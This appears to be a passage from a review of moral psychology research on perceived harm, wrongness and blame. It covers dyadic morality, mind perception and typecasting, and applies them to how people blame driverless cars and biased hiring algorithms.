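# Perceived Harm, Moral Judgment and Blame for Algorithmic Decisions

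## What do psychologists measure when they study harm, wrongness and blame?

Moral psychologists study how people judge right and wrong. In most of their experiments, people judge other people, but in newer work the wrongdoer is an algorithm, such as a program that steers a car or ranks job applicants. Much of this research concerns perceived harm, which is how harmful an act seems to an observer, regardless of the damage it actually does. According to a prominent theory called dyadic morality, people condemn an act to the degree that it looks to them like someone hurting a vulnerable victim. To test this theory, whether the wrongdoer is a person or a machine, researchers have to separate several judgments that people don't usually distinguish in everyday speech.

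An observer can ask how harmful an act was, how wrong it was, and who is to blame. These questions apply when a driverless car swerves and kills a pedestrian, and when a company's hiring algorithm, trained on past hiring records, marks down applications from women.

In the car case, a pedestrian dies, so the harm is severe. But the observer may hesitate to call the swerve wrong, since nobody intended the death, and may blame the manufacturer, a safety driver who was looking at a phone, or no one. In the hiring case, the harm is hard to picture, because each applicant loses an interview she may never hear about. The observer may still think it plainly wrong to mark people down for their sex, and may blame the employer rather than the program.

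### Harm, wrongness and blame

Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, argue that harm, as it matters to moral judgment, is a continuum that people perceive intuitively and not an objective quantity. Perceived harm can be higher or lower than the actual damage. A parent may see grave harm in a phone mast that affects nobody's health, and a biased algorithm may deny thousands of women a job while seeming harmless to everyone who uses it. Researchers usually measure perceived harm with a plain question ("How harmful was this?") and a numbered scale. The answers may not match Schein and Gray's definition of harm, which requires an intentional agent as well as damage and a victim, because a reader who rates the driverless car may be thinking only of the dead pedestrian.

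A wrongness judgment is a verdict on an act. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, separates it from simple evaluations of good and bad, from norm judgments about what is permitted or forbidden, and from blame. Breaking your own leg, for example, is bad but not morally wrong. People mostly use "wrong" for intentional acts. Malle drew 100 random uses of "morally wrong" from a billion-word collection of American English, and only one referred to arguably unintentional behavior.

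Blame is a judgment that an agent, such as a person or company, is at fault, and it can apply to accidents as well as intentional acts. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) propose in *A Theory of Blame* that people reach this judgment in steps. The observer notices that something has violated a norm, then asks whether an agent caused it and, if so, whether the agent acted intentionally. If the act was intentional, the observer considers the agent's reasons, and a good justification lowers the blame. If it was unintentional, the observer considers whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether the agent could have. In the car case, these last two questions quickly shift attention from the software to engineers who might have tested more and a safety driver who might have braked.

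The blame process stops early when there is no agent. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) write that "social perceivers blame people, not physics." A rockfall can kill a hiker and leave the family grieving and angry with nobody to blame. Whether people treat an algorithm more like the engineer or the rock is an empirical question.

The best-known evidence that wrongness and blame respond to different things comes from Cushman's *Crime and punishment* (2008). In one story, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. Cushman varied whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the heat will travel down the metal, and whether the partner gets burned or happens to let go. Every combination of these details was used, making eight versions, and Cushman did the same for seven other settings. One group of 160 people rated how wrong the behavior was, and another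 group of 160 rated how much blame the agent deserved, both from 1 to 7.

| Share of the variation in average ratings | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent believed would happen | 62% | 50% |
| What the agent wanted | 21% | 13% |
| Whether the harm occurred | 3% | 22% |

Whether the hand actually burned made almost no difference to ratings of wrongness but a good deal of difference to ratings of blame. The average ratings of wrongness and blame did not differ significantly, so a study that compares only averages could miss this distinction. That may partly explain why the evidence is mixed. Malle cites several studies in which ratings of "wrong" and "blameworthy" were similar, including one in which bad luck had a similar, modest effect on both. The wording of the questions also directs attention to different things, with "How wrong was the behavior?" pointing to the act and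 "How much blame does Jenny deserve?" pointing to Jenny and everything that followed. Malle regards this as a real difference between the two concepts, not a flaw in the questionnaire. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, still conclude from their review of the literature that wrongness depends largely on the agent's state of mind, while blame and punishment also depend on outcomes. They add that outcomes matter partly because observers infer negligence when an accident turns out badly.

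### Cause, punishment and outrage

Malle notes that "responsibility" can mean having caused something, having a duty, being capable of moral decisions, or deserving blame, and that recent moral psychology has almost entirely abandoned the word because it is so ambiguous. Causal responsibility, the narrow sense, is the degree to which an observer sees someone or something as having brought about an outcome. Even a rock or a car's software can have a high degree of it.

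Cushman opens with an example of how much causal responsibility can affect punishment. Hal and Peter both drive home drunk from the same bar and skid on the snow. Hal hits a tree and, in Massachusetts, can expect a $250 fine. Peter hits a young girl and faces two and a half to fifteen years in prison. Most people see their behavior as equally wrong, and the punishments differ because of what each man caused.

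Psychologists also measure punishment, meaning the penalty that an observer would impose or thinks the agent deserves. The measures Malle lists range from recommended jail sentences to the amount of hot chili powder that a participant stirs into someone's drink, so two findings about "punishment" may have little in common.

Outrage is an emotion, anger at a perceived wrong. *Modern Moral Psychology* (Malle and Robbins, 2025) treats moral judgments, moral sanctions and moral emotions as separate phenomena. People can be angry without blaming anyone, as when they get angry at the weather, and they can assign blame calmly, as participants in experiments often do when they rate fictitious strangers. A study that finds little outrage at a hiring algorithm has therefore not shown that people think nobody is at fault.

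### Moral agents, moral patients and the minds people see

All these judgments involve two roles, the moral agent and the moral patient. A moral agent is whoever people see as doing a good or bad deed and able to answer for it. A moral patient is whoever they see as able to suffer or benefit from a deed, and in a wrong the patient is the victim. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, point out that an adult human can be either. A puppy is only a patient, because people protect it from harm but do not hold it to account for injustice. Corporations are mostly agents, with responsibilities and few rights.

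On this view, the role people assign to something depends on what kind of mind they think it has. Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for attributing mental capacities to a person, animal, company or machine. It is a matter of perception because nobody can observe another mind directly.

Most later work builds on *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), an online survey in which people compared 13 characters: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, the respondent, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a robot named Kismet. In each survey, respondents answered a single question, such as which of two characters is more capable of feeling pain, for all 78 possible pairs. Eighteen of the questions were about mental capacities, and six were about personal reactions, such as which character one would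 rather save from destruction. The 2,040 respondents completed 2,399 surveys. They were volunteers who found the site through links, and 78% were white and 70% Christian.

The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many overlapping ratings to a few underlying scales, and found two. Perceived experience is the attributed capacity to feel, and included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy, among others. Perceived agency is the attributed capacity to think, plan, intend and act, and included self-control, morality, memory and planning. Respondents rated themselves and other adults highest on both scales, according to Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007). They saw the baby as high in experience and low in agency, God as high in agency and low in experience, the dead woman as low in both, and the robot as having some agency and very little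 experience.

The two scales also correlated with different moral reactions. Respondents thought characters high in agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience), and they would find it more painful to harm characters high in experience (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). Each correlation is based on only 13 data points, one per character, and two of those characters, God and a dead woman, are unusual cases.

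Later researchers dispute how many dimensions there are. Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, observes that several capacities in the 2007 survey belonged almost equally to both scales. Consciousness, for example, loaded 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency. With a longer list of capacities, Malle repeatedly found three dimensions, because agency split into two, one covering moral and mental self-regulation and the other covering perceiving, learning, communicating and acting in the world. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, reproduced the two scales in the United States and Canada but found three in Fiji, where social relationships formed a separate scale. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, had each participant rate around 40 entities on every capacity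 and found that a single dimension, from "no mind" to "highly developed mind", accounted for 80 to 85% of the variation. They concede that their short list of capacities could have hidden further dimensions.

The split that Malle found is the most important one for machines, because a robot can plausibly see, remember and communicate without grasping right and wrong, and a single agency score would average these abilities together. In *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) examined 36 studies and found that few measured perceived moral agency directly. Researchers often inferred it from other signs, such as blame. This is a problem for explaining blame by perceived agency, because the same rating then serves as both cause and effect.

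### How to read the experiments

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments like Cushman's, in which people read short stories that differ in one detail and rate what happened. In the simplest design, a computer randomly assigns each participant to one of two versions. Half read that a human driver swerved and half read that a driverless car did, but the stories are otherwise identical. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a reliable difference in their ratings must come from the detail that changed.

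Each person usually sees only one version, because seeing both can reveal what the researcher is testing. A participant who has just rated the human driver may rate the car identically on principle, or differently because a difference seems to be expected. Cushman's participants each read eight stories, but never the same setting twice. No individual compares the two versions under this design, so the results describe differences between groups. Vignettes are also clearer than real wrongdoing, which Kupfer and colleagues caution is often subtle and ambiguous, especially about what the wrongdoer had in mind.

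To express the size of a difference, researchers often use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around the mean). If one group's average harm rating is 5 and the other's is 6, and the standard deviation is 2, then

*d* = (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5.

As a rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even at 0.5, the two groups' ratings overlap a lot. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 69% of the higher group score above the lower group's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Because *d* is in units of spread, not scale points, it allows a rough comparison between a study with a five-point scale and one with a seven-point scale.

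To explain a difference between groups, researchers often use mediation, a statistical test of whether one variable affects an outcome through another measured variable. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, illustrate both the method and its weakness. They showed people a 12-second video of a robot, filmed either from behind, with its wiring visible, or from the front, with its humanlike face. The face made viewers more uneasy (1.77 against 1.32 on a five-point scale, a *d* of about 0.65). Those who saw it also credited the robot with more capacity to feel, and a mediation test was consistent with this perception causing the unease.

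In the first experiment, Gray and Wegner randomly assigned which video people saw, but they did not control how much feeling people attributed to the robot. Viewers who felt uneasy may have attributed feeling to it to explain their unease. Gray and Wegner acknowledged this limitation and ran a second experiment, in which they told some participants that a computer could feel hunger and fear. Unease was 3.27 in that group and 1.22 among people who read about an ordinary powerful computer. This is much better evidence that attributing feeling to a machine causes unease, though it comes from just 45 people.

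The same problem affects research on harm and blame. Suppose readers of one story rate the act as more harmful and blame the agent more than readers of another. The perceived harm may have increased the blame, or readers may have blamed the agent first and raised their harm ratings to match. A mediation test on the two ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The date of a study also matters, because people's experience of machines has changed. Someone who read the words "an algorithm decided" in 2016 had probably never held a conversation with one. *The moral psychology of artificial intelligence* (Bonnefon et al., 2024), a review of experiments on machines, was first published in September 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so much of the work it covers predates the everyday use of chatbots. Attitudes may have changed less than the technology, though. Kismet,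 the robot in the 2007 survey, communicated by gaze, facial expression and "vocal babbles." When *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) asked visitors to fairs, shops and a museum about AI in general, the average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience, much the same profile as Kismet's.

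## How could perceived harm be the core of moral judgment?

People who read "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried" conclude at once that the man did something immoral, even though "gish" is a nonsense verb from linguistics research. They have no rule against gishing to apply, only the outline of an event in which someone intentionally does something to a child and she cries.

According to dyadic morality, people judge acts by comparing them with a simple mental template of wrongdoing, made up of an intentional agent and a suffering patient. The word "dyadic" refers to this pair. Gray and colleagues first stated the theory in full in 2012. They compared the mind to Picasso, who reduced a bull to about a dozen lines, because it reduces many different wrongs to the same pair. Schein and Gray revised the theory five years later. They concede that its early claims went beyond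 the evidence, as many commentators complained at the time. Their version defines harm more carefully and includes norms and feelings alongside it.

### Why some odd acts are immoral and others are only odd

In the revised theory, a moral judgment has three ingredients: a norm violation, a negative feeling and perceived harm. Schein and Gray arrive at the list by elimination. Giving a stranger a million dollars violates everyone's expectations, but it upsets nobody, so nobody condemns it. Spitting into your own soup at a restaurant before eating it is abnormal and disgusting, and people may even call it "wrong". But it has no victim, so they don't treat it as a moral offense.

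Pornography is a useful test case because people disagree about it sharply. Suppose a woman with a sheltered upbringing sees a pornographic magazine for the first time. It breaks the norms of modesty she grew up with, and it repels her. According to the theory, she finds it only tasteless until she perceives it as harming someone, such as the women who posed for it, the men who can't stop looking at it, or a child who might find it, and then she judges it immoral.

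Schein and Gray compare the three ingredients to the heat, oxygen and fuel that a fire needs, but admit that theirs are less separate. A harmful act usually also breaks a norm and upsets people, and someone who already feels bad is more inclined to notice harm. Once people see an act as a moral matter, disgust or a strong norm can make them condemn it more harshly than they would for the harm alone.

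The same reasoning explains how a value becomes a moral one. Most people in industrialized countries value punctuality, but a man who is late for a job interview seems foolish, not immoral. If he mails his child's college application late, people judge him morally because his lateness has hurt his child. Schein and Gray think chastity, loyalty and respect for authority work the same way. Liberals and conservatives can agree that teenage sex is unchaste but disagree about whether it is immoral, because they disagree about whether it is harmful.

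### What counts as harm

In this theory, harm requires an intentional agent that causes damage to a vulnerable patient. Damage from a landslide doesn't count as harm, because there is no agent.

Condemnation should rise with each of the three elements: how capable of thought and intention the agent seems, how capable of suffering the patient seems, and how clearly the agent caused the patient's injury. In Schein and Gray's two extreme examples, almost everyone would condemn the head of a corporation who hits a two-year-old across the face, but hardly anyone would condemn a one-year-old who squashes an ant, because toddlers don't plan much and ants don't seem to feel much.

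People respond to the causal link, even though it is easy to overlook. Gray and colleagues cite an experiment by Paharia and colleagues about a drug company that raises the price of an important medicine. People blamed the drug company less when the increase came through an intermediate company than when the drug company raised the price itself, although patients paid more either way.

All three elements are also matters of perception, which is how the theory accommodates cultural differences. Brahmin Indians told the anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues that an eldest son commits a serious wrong if he eats chicken after his father's funeral. Most Americans would consider the meal harmless. The Brahmins believe that the son purifies his father's "death pollution" by eating a vegetarian diet, and that eating chicken condemns the father's soul to suffering. They therefore see the dead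 father as a patient.

People can disagree about every element in the case of pornography. A feminist critic may see the performers as patients whom an industry exploits. A defender may see the same women as agents who have chosen a reasonable way to make a living, and so see no obvious victim. If the supposed victim is the viewer's marriage, people can just as easily dispute whether pornography damages it. Child pornography has none of this ambiguity because its victims are obvious, and even people who strongly oppose all pornography regard it as much worse.

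Because the elements come in degrees, immorality has no sharp boundary. Schein and Gray think people decide whether an act is immoral the way they decide whether an animal is a bird, by comparing it with a mental template. A robin matches the template for birds better than an ostrich does, so people classify it faster and with more confidence. Murder is a similarly close match to the template for immorality. Schein and Gray's claim is about a statistical tendency, and they expect exceptions to be rare.

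### From harm to wrongness

If people use such a template, the most harmful acts should come to mind first when they think about immorality. Gray and colleagues report that when about 100 people from various cultures were asked to list one morally wrong act, 51% named killing, rape or another way of intentionally hurting someone, 19% named stealing, 10% cheating or lying, and 7% adultery. In *The Unifying Moral Dyad* (2015), Schein and Gray put the same question to 100 online workers and classified more than 90% of the answers as dyadic, among both liberals and conservatives. This percentage is a little high because they counted adultery and theft as harm along with murder, and someone could object to adultery mainly because it breaks a promise.

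The same paper tested whether people see harm quickly or only work it out afterwards. Under time pressure, participants judged whether each of 60 acts was immoral, whether it was harmful and whether it was unpleasant. They took about 600 milliseconds to label murder and rape harmful, 700 for adultery and abuse, 800 for prostitution and lying, and 850 for disrespect and gossip. The more harmful the act, the faster both liberals and conservatives labeled it immoral, even after the researchers controlled for how negative it was in general. People judged harm at least as fast as immorality. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they condemn an act first and invent a victim later to justify themselves, but speed alone can't show that one judgment causes the other.

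Another experiment in the paper examined sexual "purity", which many psychologists treat as a moral concern separate from harm. It used an implicit association test, which measures how closely people connect two ideas by how fast they sort words when the ideas share a response key. Participants sorted "incest", "bestiality" and "prostitution" as immoral, and "forget", "procrastinate" and "boring" as not immoral. They also sorted words about harm, such as "victim" and "dangerous", and words about disloyalty, such as "unfaithful" and "unpatriotic". The more people moralized impurity, the more closely they connected it with harm rather than disloyalty, regardless of their politics. Disloyalty was a reasonable comparison because the main rival theory groups purity with loyalty. But the experiment did not compare harm with disgust, which many would consider the more obvious alternative.

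When people rated bizarre acts such as rolling around in urine or selling one's soul, their ratings of harm correlated at 0.70 with their ratings of immorality. In a survey about genetically modified food, perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in moral condemnation as disgust did. Schein and Gray themselves note that these findings are correlations between self-reports.

To test whether perceived harm causes condemnation, Hester, Payne and Gray wrote sentences around meaningless verbs and changed one feature at a time. The sentence might be "John gished" or "John gished Mary," he might do it intentionally or accidentally, and she might cry or laugh. Readers condemned John more when the sentence included a second person, an intention or suffering, even though they had to answer too quickly to think it over. Since the verb had no meaning, they can't have learned beforehand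 that the act was wrong. The results show that these basic elements of harm are enough to produce condemnation. But the sentences contained hardly anything except an agent, a patient and a reaction, while real acts also come with a history, a reputation and a name.

Children seem to acquire moral rules in a similar way. The psychologist Joshua Rottman and colleagues told seven-year-olds about strange new actions, such as people covering their heads with sticks. When the children heard that the actions were harmful, they judged them immoral, and still did three months later.

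### From wrongness back to harm

The theory also includes the reverse effect: once people think an act is wrong, they tend to see harm in it, even if they have to fill in some of the details themselves. Gray and colleagues call this dyadic completion and compare it to the Kanizsa triangle, an optical illusion in which three notched discs are arranged so that viewers see a triangle that isn't drawn.

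Sometimes the missing element is the patient, as when a person burns a flag or desecrates a grave. Observers who condemn such acts also believe that someone suffers. In one study, participants read about a flag burning and then rated how painful it would be to cut a finger or stub a toe. The more immoral they thought the flag burning was, the more painful they expected the injuries to be. Participants who judged it more immoral did not rate a glass of vinegar or a tin of sardines as any grosser, so a generally worse mood does not explain the result.

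In 2014, Gray, Schein and Ward followed this up with five studies in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition*. In one, participants judged acts that were plainly harmful (such as murder), plainly harmless (such as taking the bus), or supposedly harmless but offensive (such as rubbing feces on a Bible). Half were given plenty of time and told to think carefully. The other half, who had to answer quickly and intuitively, saw more victims. If people invented victims to defend judgments they had already made, those with more time to think should have seen more.

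In another of the studies, participants first read about acts like desecrating a Bible or necrophilia and then looked at pictures of children. They rated the children as suffering more, but not as more bored. In a third, people who had read about flag burning or about a man having sex with a store-bought chicken rated unrelated injuries as more painful, but their opinion of Chinese characters stayed the same. The control ratings strengthen the design because they suggest that the offensive acts brought suffering in particular to mind. But the results don't show that anyone thought these acts had victims, since reading about an offensive act could make people notice pain elsewhere without making them believe the act caused any.

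In other cases the victim is obvious but the agent is missing, so people look further afield for someone to blame. Courts in medieval France sometimes tried animals for terrible accidents, and one convicted and hanged a pig that had been found next to a dead child. More often people attribute a tragedy to God or to evil spirits. Gray and colleagues mention a study which found that strong belief in God was more common in American states with worse health. They interpret this as a search for someone responsible for suffering, but the comparison is weak evidence because states with poor health also differ in many other ways, including income and education. The pig is an anecdote, but it is more relevant because the court treated a creature with very little capacity for planning as a criminal.

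The causal link can be missing too. Alicke found in 1992 that people held a speeding driver more responsible for a crash if he was rushing home to hide cocaine rather than an anniversary present, even though his motive didn't affect how the crash happened. Observers saw a bad man and an injured victim, and they strengthened the causal link between them.

Completion can even affect what the victim feels. Gray and Wegner gave participants electric shocks of the same voltage, and the shocks hurt more when participants believed someone had delivered them on purpose.

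The same can happen with the woman and the magazine. Suppose she had never thought about victims, but her parents had told her pornography is just wrong. She should then begin to see harm in it, most likely to children, who are the easiest victims to imagine. Opponents of pornography do claim such harms. *Moralization and Harmification* (Schein and Gray, 2016) quotes one who warned that men become addicted, cheat on their wives and may molest their own daughters.

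### How the two paths reinforce each other

Each path ends where the other begins, so together they can form a feedback loop. Schein and Gray illustrate this with the magazine. If the woman has even a slight sense that it hurts someone, she will think it is somewhat immoral. She will then look for more harm, find it, and condemn the magazine more strongly. Her friend sees the same magazine without that first suspicion, so the loop never starts and she still regards pornography as a matter of taste. Two people who began with almost the same opinion may end up unable to understand each other.

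They also use this to explain why ideas such as bullying, trauma and prejudice now cover much milder cases than before. Bullying used to mean repeated aggression by someone stronger, but it now includes a nasty comment online. As people began to see such behavior as harmful, they also began to see it as immoral, and each change encouraged the other.

If nothing opposed the loop, everything slightly objectionable would eventually become a grave sin. Schein and Gray describe two ways to counter it. The first is to point to a greater harm on the other side. Supporters of same-sex marriage emphasized what gay couples suffered by being unable to marry, and when the US Supreme Court ruled in their favor in 2015, Justice Kennedy wrote that the existing laws "harm and humiliate the children of same-sex couples." The second is to give up the worldview in which the act has a victim. People who stop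 believing in an immortal soul can no longer think that masturbation damages it. A defender of pornography could describe the harm to performers when a ban pushes their work underground, or argue that spiritual purity does not exist.

The loop is the least well supported part of the theory. Experiments support each half, but the evidence for the whole cycle is mostly historical examples, which are easy to explain after the fact. If people come to condemn a practice more, a supporter of the theory can credit the loop, and if they come to accept it, the supporter can say that an opposing harm was stronger. A good test would measure the same people's views of harm and wrongness repeatedly as an issue becomes controversial.

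### Why villains don't seem to suffer

When people use the template, they put someone in each of its two roles, and the role affects how they see that person afterwards. Gray and colleagues call this moral typecasting, after Leonard Nimoy, who had trouble convincing audiences that he was anyone but Spock, the rational character he played in *Star Trek*.

The roles of agent and patient exclude each other because a wrong normally takes two parties. Someone who takes money from his own wallet hasn't stolen anything. People credit a healthy adult with a lot of both agency and experience. But in a moral situation, the more they see someone as an agent, the less they see him as a patient, and vice versa.

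Several odd findings follow from this. Observers think that both villains and heroes feel less pain from injuries, even though heroes have done nothing to deserve it. They are also more willing to let heroes get hurt. Someone accused of wrongdoing can escape more blame by describing what he has suffered than by listing his good deeds, because the good deeds still present him as an agent. People who do something wrong in a rage may also receive less blame because they appear to be victims of their own emotions.

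People sometimes blame victims, although typecasting seems to predict that they wouldn't. Gray and colleagues reply that many studies of victim blaming made participants uncomfortable or complicit, and cite one in which participants blamed the victim only if they themselves had helped cause the suffering. Schein and Gray add that observers sometimes swap the roles of agent and victim. People who blame a woman for being raped may see her as the agent who sent mixed signals and the rapist as the one who suffers the consequences. This is consistent with the theory, but it means researchers have to measure who observers think the victim is rather than infer it from the story.

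Public arguments about pornography are often about which role to assign the performer. Critics describe her as a victim and say little about her decisions, while defenders describe her as a businesswoman and say little about whether she gets hurt. A performer may have chosen the work and also been mistreated in it, but the template makes it hard to keep both facts in mind.

### Perceived harm and gut feelings

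The most influential alternative account holds that people condemn an act because it gives them a bad gut feeling, and mention harm only to justify the feeling. Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022), in *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, tested the two accounts against each other by randomly assigning healthy young adults to take either a placebo or propranolol, a beta-blocker that dampens bodily arousal, such as a pounding heart. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had taken which. Participants then rated how immoral, harmful and disgusting they found everyday wrongs, such as lying, and unusual ones, such as sex with a corpse.

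Perceived harm predicted how immoral people judged acts to be in every kind of scenario. Disgustingness also predicted these judgments, mainly for acts like sex with a corpse. Propranolol had no direct effect on the judgments, although it should have made people condemn the acts less if literal gut feelings drive moral judgment. The drug only changed how much ratings of disgustingness contributed to the judgments, and only for the unusual acts.

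This experiment is stronger evidence about the effect of arousal than about the effect of perceived harm, because the researchers controlled who took the drug but not how harmful participants thought the acts were. The link between perceived harm and immorality is therefore again a correlation. The results also led Gray and colleagues to qualify the theory. They now think moral judgment depends jointly on how harmful an act seems and on people's emotional reaction to it, and that the two are too intertwined to treat as rival explanations. Perceived harm remains the more consistent influence.

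### Who looks like a victim

If everyone condemns harm, the many disagreements between liberals and conservatives need explaining. Gray and Pratt (2025) reviewed cultural and political differences together in *Morality in our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, for the *Annual Review of Psychology*. In the largest recent test, *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026) argue that the two sides share a harm-based moral mind but disagree about who is especially vulnerable to mistreatment.

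The researchers conducted twelve studies. According to the University at Buffalo (2026), these included surveys and experiments and had more than 6,000 participants in total. People disagreed about the vulnerability of four clusters of targets, which the researchers call the Environment, the Othered, the Powerful and the Divine. Liberals tended to see some groups as very vulnerable and others as hardly vulnerable at all. Conservatives tended to see vulnerability as more evenly spread across groups and more dependent on the individual.

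These assumptions predicted moral judgments, implicit attitudes and charitable behavior. They also explained the connection between ideology and moral judgment, usually better than the separate "foundations" of the main rival theory did. Most importantly, Womick and colleagues changed people's moral evaluations by experimentally changing their assumptions about vulnerability. This fills part of the gap left by the propranolol study, because the researchers manipulated an element of harm instead of only asking about it. However, they manipulated only one of the three elements, and they are proponents of the theory.

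Given this finding, whether the woman in the pornography example sees a victim in the magazine may depend on assumptions she already held about whether women as a group are easy to exploit, or whether something sacred can be injured.

### What should happen when the agent is a machine

The theory does not require the agent to be human, so it should also apply to a driverless car that kills a pedestrian and to a hiring algorithm that marks down women.

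People attribute some agency to machines, but less than they attribute to an adult. An act by a weak agent matches the template less well, so it should seem less wrong than the same act by a person. This should be true of both the car and the hiring algorithm, but more so of the algorithm, because the other elements of the template are also weak in the hiring case. The applicants' suffering is hard to picture, and it is hard to see how a line in a résumé led to someone not getting an interview. In the driving case, only the agent is in doubt, because the pedestrian is dead and everyone can see that the car hit her.

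The prediction that the machine will receive a lower rating applies to harm as the theory defines it. If participants rate only the damage, there is no reason to expect a lower rating.

Dyadic completion works in the opposite direction. When someone suffers and there is no clear culprit, observers should look for one. They may blame the car itself, in which case they should begin to talk as though it had meant to cause the harm, much as the French court treated the pig. Or they may blame the company that sold the car, the engineers who tested it, or the safety driver who was looking at a phone. Because completion starts from suffering, the search should be more intense after a death than after a rejected application.

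The theory does not settle whether observers will blame only the machine or also the people involved, but typecasting offers some guidance. If people believe a machine can't feel anything, they are unlikely to see it as a patient. It can't win sympathy by suffering, as a remorseful human driver might, so they can readily cast it as the agent. But if news reports describe how the accident ruined the safety driver's life, observers should blame her less and look for someone else to blame, perhaps the company, which people don't think of as able to suffer.

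The drug-price experiment suggests that people may blame an employer less for rejecting women through an algorithm than for having its own managers turn them away. Like the drug company that raised its price through another firm, the employer has placed an intermediary between itself and the victims, which makes the causal link less clear. This would counter people's tendency to look for a culprit behind the machine, and should outweigh it most easily when few people notice that anyone has been hurt.

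Because it has forces pulling in both directions, the theory could explain almost any single result. It can attribute mild judgments of a machine to the machine's weak mind, and harsh ones to people completing the dyad. It makes a firmer prediction only if an experiment varies the machine's apparent mind and the victim's suffering separately. For example, an experiment could describe a car that swerves into a pedestrian, varying whether the car mechanically follows lane markings or weighs its options, and whether the pedestrian is bruised or killed. For the same injury, the swerve should seem more wrong when the car weighs its options. People should search hardest for a human culprit when the simple car kills someone, because that story has an obvious victim and hardly any agent.

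## Is harm really necessary or sufficient for judging an act wrong?

In January 2025 Gray published *Outraged*, a book for general readers that states the theory more boldly than the journal articles do. Deseret News (2025) quotes its central claim, that feelings of harm are "the master key of morality" and that all people judge acts as wrong "based on how harmful they feel." This claim would be false if perceived harm were either unnecessary for judging an act wrong, meaning that people condemn some acts in which they see no harm, or insufficient, meaning that they accept some acts in which they do see harm.

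*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* objects that Gray and colleagues treat an intentional agent and a vulnerable patient as necessary and sufficient conditions for judging an act wrong, although decades of research show that people categorize more flexibly. The objection is only partly fair, because Schein and Gray describe a tendency with rare exceptions. A large class of ordinary counterexamples could refute that claim, but a single odd one couldn't.

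### Disgusting acts with no obvious victim

In a story the psychologist Jonathan Haidt wrote to rule out every obvious harm, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex while on vacation together. They use two kinds of contraception, both enjoy it, and agree to keep it secret and never do it again. Most readers still say that they did something wrong.

*The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes an experiment in which Haidt and two colleagues told undergraduates at the University of Virginia a story about incest, another about cannibalism, and a third about stealing to save a loved one's life. They also offered the students a glass of juice into which they had dipped a sterilized cockroach, and asked them to sign away their souls after death. They expected the students to weigh both sides of the theft, but to reject everything else immediately without being able to explain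 why. If a student objected that incest causes birth defects, the interviewer could point out that the couple in the story had used contraception. Students often gave up their reasons without changing their judgment.

Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, meaning that someone holds firmly to a moral judgment but can't justify it. *Just wrong?* reports the same effect in a Chinese sample, an Indian sample and a mixed sample mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, so it isn't limited to American students. But not every part of the original experiment concerned morality. A student who refuses the juice finds it disgusting but may not think drinking it is immoral.

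Haidt and other psychologists later developed Moral Foundations Theory, the main rival to dyadic morality. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* describes it as the view that human morality grew out of evolved adaptations to recurring social problems. The theory originally had five foundations: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. It explains many disagreements between liberals and conservatives by how much weight people give each foundation, since someone can care a great deal about harm and fairness but little about loyalty and authority. On this view, a reader who condemns Julie and Mark is responding directly to impurity and doesn't need to see a victim.

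On the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto, three proponents of moral foundations theory, insist only that people are prepared in advance to treat at least five kinds of concern as moral. They compare what people are born with to a "first draft" that each culture revises, and they don't think of the foundations as five sealed compartments in the brain.

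### Do people see harm in these acts after all?

Schein and Gray reply that the researchers considered these acts harmless but the participants didn't. In SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, they point out that a conservative who believes in hell may see gay marriage as a path to endless torment. After they made this argument in a newspaper, a Southern Baptist preacher wrote to thank them for recognizing that his congregation opposed gay marriage because they thought it harmful. They also report that ratings of harm and impurity correlate at 0.87, high enough to raise doubts that the two measure different things.

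People do perceive victims in acts that may seem to have none. In *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which participants considered who might suffer if someone defiled a dead animal. The most common answer was the animal itself (40%), followed by the person doing it (35%) and society (5%).

According to *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, purity rules concern "higher-order harms", which people see only if they hold a particular worldview. A child quickly understands why she shouldn't bite her sister, but she has to learn her community's beliefs about pork before she can understand why eating it is wrong. Similarly, toddlers who hate to see anyone suffer will happily touch feces.

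The reply shows that researchers often described acts as "harmless" when participants did not see them that way. It doesn't show that the participants condemned the acts because of the perceived harm. According to dyadic morality itself, people who already condemn an act tend to infer a victim, so they would report harm in incest whether perceiving harm caused their judgment or followed from it. To show that perceived harm is necessary, a study would have to remove it and find that the condemnation disappeared too.

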